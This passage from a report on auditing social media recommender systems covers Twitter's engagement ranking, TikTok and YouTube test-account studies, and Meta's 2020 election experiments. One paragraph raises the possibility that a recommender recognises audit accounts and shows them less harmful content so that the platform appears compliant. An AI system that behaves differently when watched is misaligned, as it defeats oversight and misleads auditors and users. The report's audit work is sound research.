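| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, less hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
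| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and hostility that Twitter's ranking added, and readers were happier. The resulting timeline was still slightly angrier than the chronological one, so people evidently want some angry tweets. Its effect on feelings about the other side did not differ significantly from the effect of Twitter's ranking. People also wanted far more of the tweets in it, but that result is circular because the researchers used the same answers to pick the tweets.

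The reduction in hostility also had a drawback, because the new timeline achieved it almost entirely by removing tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents made up 33% of its political tweets, compared with 34% under Twitter's ranking. Of the three timelines, it had the highest share of tweets from the reader's own side. By contrast, earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may be more willing to say they want to avoid the other party than another religion.

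The variant halved the share of political tweets that attacked opponents, to 17%, without giving people fewer of the tweets they wanted. Its half-point penalty for hostility is smaller than the gap between one answer and the next, so a hostile tweet that the reader wants still ranks above a polite one that the reader is indifferent to. The penalty changes the order only of tweets that would otherwise tie, and many did. The researchers chose to reduce hostility without asking participants whether they wanted less of it towards their opponents, so a platform that did the same would have to defend the goal as a judgement about what is good for public debate.

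Reordering 18 tweets is also very different from running a feed. Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of the tweets, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce, whereas a platform could look for them among millions. Northwestern University (2026) describes a longer experiment with three working feeds: one ranked by engagement, one chronological, and one that demoted toxic posts and people who post exceptionally often. The researchers analysed roughly 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

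### Does this show that the proxy failed?

The survey answers are also a proxy for what is good for people. Economists often trust choices more than statements because people may say what sounds respectable. Someone who enjoys political fights, for example, might not admit it in a survey. The audit guards against some survey errors by mixing the tweets from both timelines, so a participant who says yes to nearly everything or gets tired halfway through affects both about equally. But reluctance to admit wanting angry tweets would count mainly against the timeline with more of them.

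The 806 participants were also younger and more Democratic than regular Twitter users. 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% of regular users in a large 2020 election survey. This matters because the ranking doubled the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets shown to left-leaning participants, from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning participants, the share of left-leaning tweets stayed at 21%. Participants may have rejected some tweets because they came from political opponents. A user might consider showing those tweets a failure of the feed, but someone worried about echo chambers would probably welcome it.

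The chronological timeline favours accounts that post often, so it is not a neutral baseline either. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological timelines and only 14 times in the ranked ones. The preference for chronological political tweets may partly be a preference for news agencies over commentators. That would still be a fault in the ranking, but it would have little to do with anger.

The ranking also affects the chronological timeline, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and authors learn to write what it promotes. If the ranking has made everyone's tweets angrier, the chronological timeline is angrier too, and comparing the two timelines underestimates the full effect.

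Tweets by Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked timelines, filling about 8% of all the places, but only 151 times in the chronological ones. No other account gained nearly as much. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to promote his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the difference between the timelines came from a management decision rather than from optimising engagement, and an outside comparison can't separate the two.

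The audit therefore gives good evidence that in February 2023 Twitter's ranking selected angrier political tweets than a chronological timeline would have, and that these participants wanted fewer of them. It gives much weaker evidence that engagement had failed as a proxy for satisfaction in general, since participants slightly preferred the ranked timeline as a whole. Whether the ranking was bad for public debate depends on effects over months, which a survey about single tweets can't measure.

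### Values and the "For You" page

In a newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about their values instead of individual tweets. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) presents the study as evidence that X, formerly Twitter, wrongly treats outrage as interest.

The researchers recruited 715 Americans who used X in September and October 2024. The paper describes a sample matched to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship, which is weaker than the random selection Stanford HAI reports. Participants filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of basic values, a widely used list of 19 values that include tolerance, humility and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from their "For You" page and from their "Following" feed, which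 shows accounts they have chosen, so the comparison did not rely on an API for the baseline. The researchers then assessed which values the posts expressed.

Posts from accounts that participants followed tended to match the participants' values, but the posts that X's ranking was more likely to promote tended to clash with them. Participants mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but the posts they replied to were often at odds with their values.

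Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But if each reply counted ten times as much as any other interaction, replies would make up about 42% of the weighted total.

The researchers write in an article on the technology site Stuff that the promoted posts were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. Readers can infer little about the size of either effect from this ratio, because the figure for Republicans could be close to zero. Ziv Epstein, the lead author, told 404 Media that he did not know why the two groups differed. X may carry more right-wing content, or Democrats may be quicker to reply to posts they dislike.

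The paper describes a "runaway" feedback loop in which people reply to posts that offend them and X then shows them more of these posts. The loop is plausible, but the study was observational and did not test it by changing the weight of replies for some users. People who see many offensive posts will also reply to more of them, whatever caused the posts to appear.

Users may also want to see posts that clash with their values. Someone who cares about tolerance, for example, may want to know what an intolerant politician has said. The 2023 audit could detect this because participants answered questions about each tweet. A questionnaire about values can't, but it has the advantage that nobody has to rate 18 posts in a row.

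The same research group has built a tool that reorders a feed by the values its user chooses. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the tool's rankings with engagement-based rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists put every pair of posts in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. The average tau was 0.06, which means the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

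Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings fundamentally fail to reflect users' desired values, but values are only part of what people want from a feed. A ranking by subject matter, such as one that showed a tennis fan more tennis, might agree with the value ranking as rarely as the current ranking does. In the group's experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants recognised a feed built around one chosen value 72.6% of the time. With several values, this fell to 61.5%, still better than chance. Epstein warns that such feeds could become echo chambers, as the audit's stated-preference timeline had begun to do.

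### X's reply

When the study came out in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed its explanation. In a post quoted by 404 Media, he said that X's prediction of replies had been the biggest contributor to "ragebait", and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He added that in July X had begun giving this prediction 15 times as much weight for posts by friends, and that this had reduced ragebait about tenfold.

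The change would favour ordinary conversation over fights with strangers, though an argument with a friend gets the same boost. Bier did not say how X defined or counted ragebait. Both outside studies used data from before the change, so neither can confirm the reduction.

Researchers could have tested Bier's claim by surveying a panel of users every month. As a rough guide to the cost, the 2023 audit's 2,026 completed surveys, at $10 each, come to about $20,000 in payments to participants. A fall in unwanted political posts after July, compared with the same people's chronological feeds, would have supported his account. But the surveys would have had to start before X announced anything, because researchers could not have collected June's responses afterward.

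## Test accounts and donated data: audits of YouTube and TikTok without the company's help

Researchers have studied YouTube and TikTok with both test accounts and data donation, and their results seem to conflict. On TikTok, accounts that lingered on sad videos soon received many more of them. On YouTube, accounts that copied real people's viewing and then blindly followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than those people did.

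### From a new account to a comparison

An auditor creates accounts, scripts how each will behave and records the videos the feed shows them. The auditor then sorts the videos by subject and compares the results with those of a control account. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, used this design to repeat earlier audits. They gave each account a random name, email address and date of birth, and used a proxy server to place it in a chosen country. The accounts ran in pairs, and each account was to scroll through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart so that TikTok could adapt. In the basic version, both accounts watched every video to the end or for two minutes, whichever was shorter. In the other versions, one account differed from its partner in one respect, such as its location or how long it watched certain videos.

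The partner is necessary because two accounts that behave identically still get different feeds. Mosnar and colleagues compared videos by their hashtags, so that two videos sharing 2 of 10 hashtags were 20% similar. The feeds of two identical accounts were only 10% similar on average. An auditor who compared one account that liked sad videos with one that liked cheerful videos would find a large difference even if TikTok had ignored the likes.

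The choice of measure can also change the result. By this strict measure, accounts in different countries mostly had feeds about a tenth as alike as accounts in the same country. By a looser one, which counted two videos as alike if they shared one hashtag, similarity fell only from 80–90% within a country to about 65% between countries. Some auditors use human reviewers instead of hashtags, and others use a language model. In *From Walls to Windows*, Bekavac, Garcia and colleagues (2024) introduced SOAP, an open-source tool that uses a language model, and they recommend testing the model's consistency before each new use. Test accounts running on SOAP collected TikTok videos before the 2024 US election and Instagram posts around the German election of February 2025, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026).

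Showing an interest in one topic is enough to change a test account's TikTok feed. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), researchers ran six accounts scripted to show an interest in video games, each of which watched about 1,700 to 3,000 videos. Gaming made up 53% to 66% of the videos in their feeds. Food, a topic the accounts were not scripted to show interest in, made up 2% to 4%.

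### What real users' records add

Donated records show what a feed recommends to real people rather than to scripted test accounts. European data protection law lets anyone request their own data from a company, and on TikTok this includes the videos the account has viewed. TikTok plays one video at a time, so the data also includes videos the person skipped. A YouTube viewing history omits the recommendations the person ignored.

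Many people who are asked to donate their data never do. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 TikTok users who had completed a survey to donate their data. Of these, 430 signed up, but only 227, or 14% of the people invited, followed through. The paper attributes the dropout to worries about privacy. TikTok's file also goes back only 180 days, and it lists links and times without describing the videos, so researchers have to look up each one.

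*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods, using 9.2 million video views donated by 347 people and recordings from five automated accounts. According to Mosnar and colleagues, the paper concluded that TikTok chose 30% to 50% of videos based on a user's interests and behaviour.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. For *YouTube Regrets*, published in 2021, 37,380 people installed a browser extension, and 1,662 of them sent in 3,362 reports over about ten months. Recommendations accounted for 71% of the reports, but that share is weak evidence on its own because much of what people watch on YouTube is recommended anyway. Volunteers were also 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for, which is better evidence. If all other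 videos were reported at the same rate as searched-for ones, recommendations would need to make up only about 64% of viewing to produce 71% of the reports.

Where Mozilla knew which videos a volunteer had watched beforehand, 43.6% of the recommendations they regretted were unrelated to those videos. This counts against the idea that people only regret more of what they asked for. But a recommender sometimes has to suggest unfamiliar subjects to learn whether a person likes them, and people who search for a video have a better idea of what they will get. Only 4% of those who installed the extension reported anything, and they were volunteers with an interest in the problem. Unlike test accounts, the reports record whether people regretted what they watched, but they don't show what the volunteers would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else.

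### Separating the recommender from the viewer

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how much partisan viewing comes from the recommender and how much from the viewer. They selected 125 histories of 120 YouTube videos each from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans, collected between October 2021 and December 2022. In 32 of the histories the news was almost all centrist, and the other 93 came from people with a far-right news diet.

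For each history, four test accounts watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three took YouTube's suggestions: one always chose the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar's first 30 videos and the last picked at random from the first 15 on the home page. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave each video a score for the political leaning of its channel and calculated

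viewer's preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos.

If the recommender had pushed people towards extremes, this difference would be negative. It was small for centrist viewers but positive for far-right viewers across all three kinds of recommendation, and it grew with the amount of far-right material in their history. A test with far-left histories gave similar results. People who had just watched several far-right videos close together also went on to watch more partisan videos than the accounts that followed recommendations did. Hosseinmardi and colleagues infer that such bursts reflect a change in the viewer's interests rather than an overreaction by YouTube.

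They also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's viewing changes. Accounts copied a far-right viewer's history for 30 videos, then switched to a moderate viewer's. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after an average of 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few remained on the home page after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the home page but not in the sidebar.

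The method separates the effect of following recommendations from the effect of the viewer's own choices, but it doesn't show what people would watch without a recommender. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. An account that picks at random watches one of them 10% of the time, while a person who likes such videos might pick one 50% of the time. The method reasonably attributes the extra 40 percentage points to preference, because the person chose the videos, but that person might have watched fewer of them if the sidebar had offered none. The method also misses any influence YouTube had on the person's tastes before the recording began.

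The findings are limited partly because the accounts compressed several months of viewing into two or three days and the panel covered only desktop computers. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce viewing of borderline videos, so the results cannot settle whether it radicalised people before then.

### Sad videos on TikTok

For *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International tested what TikTok recommends to children who show an interest in sadness or mental health. Researchers used more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States, and also simulated users by hand. Amnesty reports that within 20 minutes of a new account signalling an interest in mental health, more than half of the videos TikTok showed it were about mental health struggles.

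The follow-up, Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), began with three accounts in France, also registered as 13-year-olds. A researcher watched each video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. Sad videos appeared in all three feeds within five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, nearly every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Within three hours of viewing, all three feeds had included videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

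The researchers then used one account's viewing history to run a more controlled test. They replayed five parts of this history, each on two new accounts, watching each video for as long as the original account had. After a 30-minute wait, they collected at least 201 recommendations for each account without reporting any further viewing to TikTok, so that collecting them would not change the feed. They compared these accounts with baseline accounts that had watched only harmless videos.

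When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9% of its history, almost 13% of the recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, 16% of the recommendations were sad. The margin of error for the first result would be about 3 percentage points if its 402 recommendations were independent. They came from only two accounts, so the true margin is wider, but the increase is probably too large to be chance. Watching videos about self-harm and suicide also led to more recommendations of such videos, but the effect was weaker.

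The original account had rewatched sad videos and skipped most others, so it signalled a much stronger interest in sadness than 4.9% suggests. Any recommender that learns from viewing time would show such an account more sad videos, just as TikTok showed the gaming accounts more games. The baseline accounts don't show whether an equally strong interest in football would have grown as fast. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Srba, 2026) addresses this question for divisive subjects by comparing them with popular neutral ones.

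If a feed's goal includes protecting children, it fails when it treats an already unhappy child's interest in despair like an interest in football. TikTok has also said it takes measures to "prevent the display of concentrated content" on subjects such as sadness and hopelessness. Amnesty International calls these measures ineffective, and they clearly didn't prevent concentration on its three manual accounts. An outsider can't tell whether the feed would have been worse without the measures.

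TikTok did not comment on the findings before publication. Amnesty International asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider them in its investigation of TikTok.

### Amplification and moderation in the same feed

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Audit | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, YouTube | Recommended videos with searched-for ones | Recommended videos 40% more likely to draw a report |
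| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, YouTube | Recommended videos with the person's own next videos | Recommended videos less partisan, especially for far-right viewers |
| Amnesty International, TikTok (2025) | Sad videos watched with sad videos recommended afterwards | Share rose from 4.9% to almost 13% |
| *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* | A subject of interest with one that the accounts did not seek | 53–66% against 2–4% |

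The platforms and subjects differ, and TikTok may simply respond more strongly than YouTube, but one recommender could produce both kinds of result. For example, a recommender might make 15% of the videos in a feed about a subject once a user has shown an interest in it. A user whose earlier viewing was 5% about that subject would then see three times as much of it, while a user who would have chosen it 40% of the time would see much less than they would have picked. Amnesty International's accounts resemble the first user, and the heaviest far-right viewers resemble the second.

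Amnesty International's figures are compatible with such a pattern, since the share of sad videos grew by a factor of about 2.6 from the lower starting point and 2.1 from the higher one, but two points are too few to establish a trend. Still, a finding that YouTube makes committed partisans' viewing more moderate would be little reassurance about a 13-year-old who has just started watching sad videos on TikTok.

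Audits of YouTube alone have also disagreed. Earlier studies that used accounts or people following fixed rules found ideological bias in the recommendations, while studies that followed panels of real users found no growth in radical viewing over time. Hosseinmardi and colleagues explain that the first kind of study has no record of what a comparable person would have chosen to watch, and the second has no record of what YouTube offered. Neither can therefore measure how much the recommender contributed, even if its observations are accurate.

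### How far to trust the results

Results from one year may not hold in another. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, found that following a creator affected the feed more than anything else they tested apart from location and language. Watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the work in January and February 2025, watching had a stronger effect than following or liking. Earlier studies had also found that watching more than 75% of a video added little effect, but in the new audit, watching a video for four times its length had a strong effect.

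TikTok may have changed in the meantime, but the audit methods also changed. In some earlier scripts, accounts watched a smaller proportion of each video on their supposed interests than of other videos. After the new audit, Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok. The viewing histories were almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, so TikTok may never have registered these actions. The new audit therefore cannot establish that likes and follows have become less important.

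Repeating the work took about nine person-months. One earlier team's code was incomplete and another's was no longer available. Advertisements now made up about a quarter of the feed, and changes to TikTok's website broke the software several times. TikTok also banned five of the accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards.

Another weakness is that scripted accounts don't behave like real users. Donated records show that people leave most TikTok videos unfinished, but the accounts in Mosnar and colleagues' basic script watched nearly everything to the end. Amnesty International's accounts skipped every video that wasn't about sadness or mental health, which few children would do. But they also never liked, shared or searched for anything, so they gave TikTok less information than a real teenager would.

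*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes rule-based accounts as "flat" and proposes using AI agents to run test accounts instead. An agent could react to a video's content and behave in more varied ways. But its behavior would be harder to keep the same across two accounts, and a language model may imitate a lonely 13-year-old inaccurately. Hosseinmardi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by replaying what real people had watched, though this required a commercial panel.

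Most platforms' terms of service forbid automated accounts (Meßmer and Degeling 2023, *Auditing Recommender Systems*). Mosnar and colleagues argue that the DSA nevertheless permits research with such accounts when it concerns systemic risks, but platforms have still banned test accounts.

Meßmer and Degeling also warn that a recommender might recognise test accounts and treat them differently. A company could then appear to meet a limit on harmful videos while real users saw more of them. To check, auditors can compare the test accounts' feeds with donated records from people of similar age, location and viewing habits. If the test accounts were shown far fewer harmful videos, that would be a reason to investigate but not proof of deception, because donors may differ from the test accounts in ways nobody recorded. The comparison also needs enough donors who watch harmful videos, and they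 are probably rare. Only about 1% of the viewing histories in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' panel showed a far-right news diet.

### Inferring the objective from its effects

If two groups of accounts differ only in how long they watch certain videos, and their feeds diverge more than the feeds of identical accounts do, then viewing time affects the recommendations. A test-account audit can show that a proxy such as viewing time has an effect, in which direction, and roughly how large it is, but not how much weight the proxy has compared with other signals or what the company wants to achieve by using it.

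TikTok's response to sad videos would look much the same whether the system maximised viewing time or maximised predicted satisfaction and had learned that people who rewatch sad videos rate them highly. The second system would have a better objective on paper but could still fail the same child. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) makes the general point that methods based on outputs can show how a system behaves, but not why. Le Merrer (2026) adds that YouTube's recommender uses thousands of input features, and test accounts exercise only a fraction of them.

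An outsider may be able to check whether a platform keeps a promise without knowing what its feed optimizes for. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) proposes using audits of this kind to strengthen checks on whether platforms comply with the DSA. TikTok's promise to prevent concentrated sad content is hard to test because it sets no numerical limit. If TikTok had said that at most 10% of the videos shown to a 13-year-old in any hour would be sad or depressive, the three manual accounts would have been enough to show a breach.

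## Meta's 2020 election experiments and the ranking changes made during them

It takes a randomised experiment to show how a different feed would have affected the same people, because test accounts and donated records can't. Meta let outside academics run several such experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made dozens of emergency changes to the ranked feed while the experiment was running. Two experiments on X, run without the company's help, found political effects.

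### Independence by permission

Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team. Both belonged to Social Science One, which arranges partnerships between companies and academics. Its founders had recommended them to Meta, and they recruited other members, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

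Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They pre-registered the studies and had the final say over design, interpretation and wording. Only Meta's researchers handled the raw data on individual users, but the academics checked the code and could watch the analyses run on a shared screen.

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent rapporteur and attended more than 500 hours of its meetings. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think other projects should copy it. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics design new ways to rank the feed.

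The academics on one paper asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After Science had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the company could have supplied network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything, which seriously limits outsiders who don't know what to ask.

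### Different feeds, similar opinions

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the chronological-feed experiment. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and included about 23,000 Facebook users and a separate group of Instagram users, all of whom had agreed to take part. The researchers randomly moved some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the others kept the ranked feed.

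People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers had expected polarisation to fall, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, but they found no significant change in polarisation or political attitudes.

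A companion experiment removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Although Facebook's employees had found earlier that rewarding reshares helped false content spread, removing them didn't reduce polarisation either, and it left people knowing less about politics, according to Wagner, whom Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes. People presumably learned less because reshares had carried ordinary news as well as rumours.

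Other experiments in the project gave similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports no detectable effects from removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election.

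Meta had suggested finishing the feed experiments first, and its researchers told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. That order suited the company, but experiments are also quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the first papers added to evidence that its platforms' key features "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal Science both thought his statement went too far, and Wagner added that no serious researcher had blamed social media alone.

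Three months around an election may also be a poor time to look for changes in political attitudes. Wagner would have preferred to begin almost two years earlier and run the experiments at different times, but the academics had only a few months to prepare.

### Sixty-three emergency measures

Around election day, 3 November 2020, Meta began introducing 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary changes intended to limit false claims about voter fraud. These changed the ranked feed, which was the control condition in the experiment. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, "Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?", Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues warned that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking reduces misinformation compared with a chronological feed.

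Bagchi and colleagues combined a Meta dataset on views of links to more than a thousand news sources with ratings of those sources' accuracy. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

By a rough calculation, the measures might account for about half of the difference between the two feeds, assuming they cut the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by 24% and left the chronological feed alone. If the chronological feed's untrustworthy share is set at 100, the ranked feed's is 59.1. Without the measures, the ranked feed's share would have been about 78 (59.1 / 0.76), still 22% below the chronological feed's.

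The right correction could be smaller, because the measures began nearly six weeks into a 13-week experiment, or larger, because a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden some of their effect. The two studies also measured different things. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sources with poor accuracy ratings, while Guess and colleagues counted anything posted by accounts with at least two reports against them.

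According to Jackson's *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures* (2024), Guess and colleagues stood by their results and said they had always presented them as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had written that a different alternative to the ranked feed might have produced different results, but that caveat doesn't cover changes to the ranked feed itself. A Science editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), raised the possibility that the measures had influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

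The critique weakens the finding on attitudes less, because the two groups still saw very different feeds for three months and their opinions did not measurably diverge. But for part of that time the ranked feed contained unusually little misinformation, so the experiment can't rule out an effect from the usual ranking.

### Which version did the experiment test?

Outsiders still do not know what most of the 63 measures did or when they were in force. Jackson helped write a memo for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The memo, which later leaked, describes 12 of the measures and gives their dates.

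One measure reduced the distribution of posts that might be hate speech or incitement, in proportion to the probability of a violation calculated by Meta's software. A post with a 40% probability of breaking the rules lost 40% of its distribution. Meta withdrew this measure in early December and restored it after the Capitol attack. On 30 November, it had stopped demoting posts with phrases about voter fraud. Another measure, which removed groups less than 21 days old from recommendations, apparently never ended.

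The experiment's control group therefore saw at least three different feeds: one before the election, one with the emergency measures, and one after Meta had withdrawn some of them. The published effect is an average over all three, so it describes the ranking Facebook used that autumn. Anyone who applies it to the feed of 2019 or 2026 is assuming that the differences in ranking do not matter.

Pre-registration could not prevent this, because it commits the researchers to a plan but leaves the company free to change the system. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not register even major changes, and that a company could improve its feed while it is being studied. There is no sign that Meta did this in 2020, when it had an obvious reason unrelated to the study to change its feed, but the results would look the same either way.

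Researchers can use company announcements to compile a list of changes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) includes one, with entries such as a move against "engagement bait" in December 2017. These lists miss any changes the company doesn't announce. Bagchi and colleagues could see the drop in 2020 only because they had Meta's data on links. By 2024, Meta had not updated that data for two years. A permanent control group on a fixed version of the feed would make unannounced changes easier to detect.

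A later paper from the collaboration, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. It studied posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. Such posts made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of them. For three months around the election, the researchers removed these posts from the feeds of half of almost 16,000 volunteers. Exposure fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes tracked on each platform, including belief in false claims, changed measurably.

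Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, calls this good science in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) but warns against reading too much into it. The emergency measures had already removed some of the same material from the control group's feed. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. It also counted a source as trustworthy unless Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged it at least twice.

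Nobody can repeat this experiment in the United States, because Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025. *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* summarises Kevin Munger's broader complaint that the studies produced precise estimates for platforms that change too fast for anyone to replicate the studies.

### Switching X's feed on and off

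Researchers can run a randomised experiment without a platform's permission if users can choose their own feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users in the United States to the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. A total of 4,965 people completed the study. As mentioned earlier, the ranked feed moved opinions to the right.

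Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the ranking on and of switching it off. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
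| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In every row but the last, the effect of switching the ranking on is statistically significant and the effect of switching it off is not. Among those who switched to the ranked feed, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

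Conservative content made up 17% of posts in the ranked feed and 15% in the chronological feed, while posts from news organisations made up 11% and 27%. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that if these people had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left it.

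This could explain the null result on Facebook, where the experiment only took people off a ranked feed they were already using. Accounts they had followed because of the ranking stayed in their chronological feed, so a test that only switches the ranking off can miss an effect the ranking had years earlier.

The explanation is plausible but not proven, because participants had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who change a default setting may also differ in ways nobody measured. Most of the evidence that participants stayed on their assigned feed comes from their own reports.

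The researchers who studied X independently acknowledge that the company could also have altered the ranking during their study without their knowledge. They did have their own record of what X was showing, because several hundred participants used a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both feeds.

### Moving hostile posts

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only one part of X's feed. Their browser extension intercepted the "For You" page and sent the posts to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile.

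The ten-day experiment took place in the summer of 2024 and had 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days. A 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives the detailed results. Moving hostile posts down the feed reduced exposure to them by 91% and made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel test, adding hostile posts increased exposure by 23% and made people feel 2.5 degrees colder.

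These effects are small and uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first and −4.79 to −0.17 for the second. Oddly, a much smaller change in exposure had an effect at least as large, possibly because the added posts all agreed with the reader's politics. Participants reported feeling less angry and sad while hostile posts were scarce, but this difference was gone by the survey after the experiment.

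Neither change significantly affected time on X, likes or reposts. A company might therefore be able to demote such posts without losing much engagement, though a study of this size could have missed a modest drop.

### Why the findings differ

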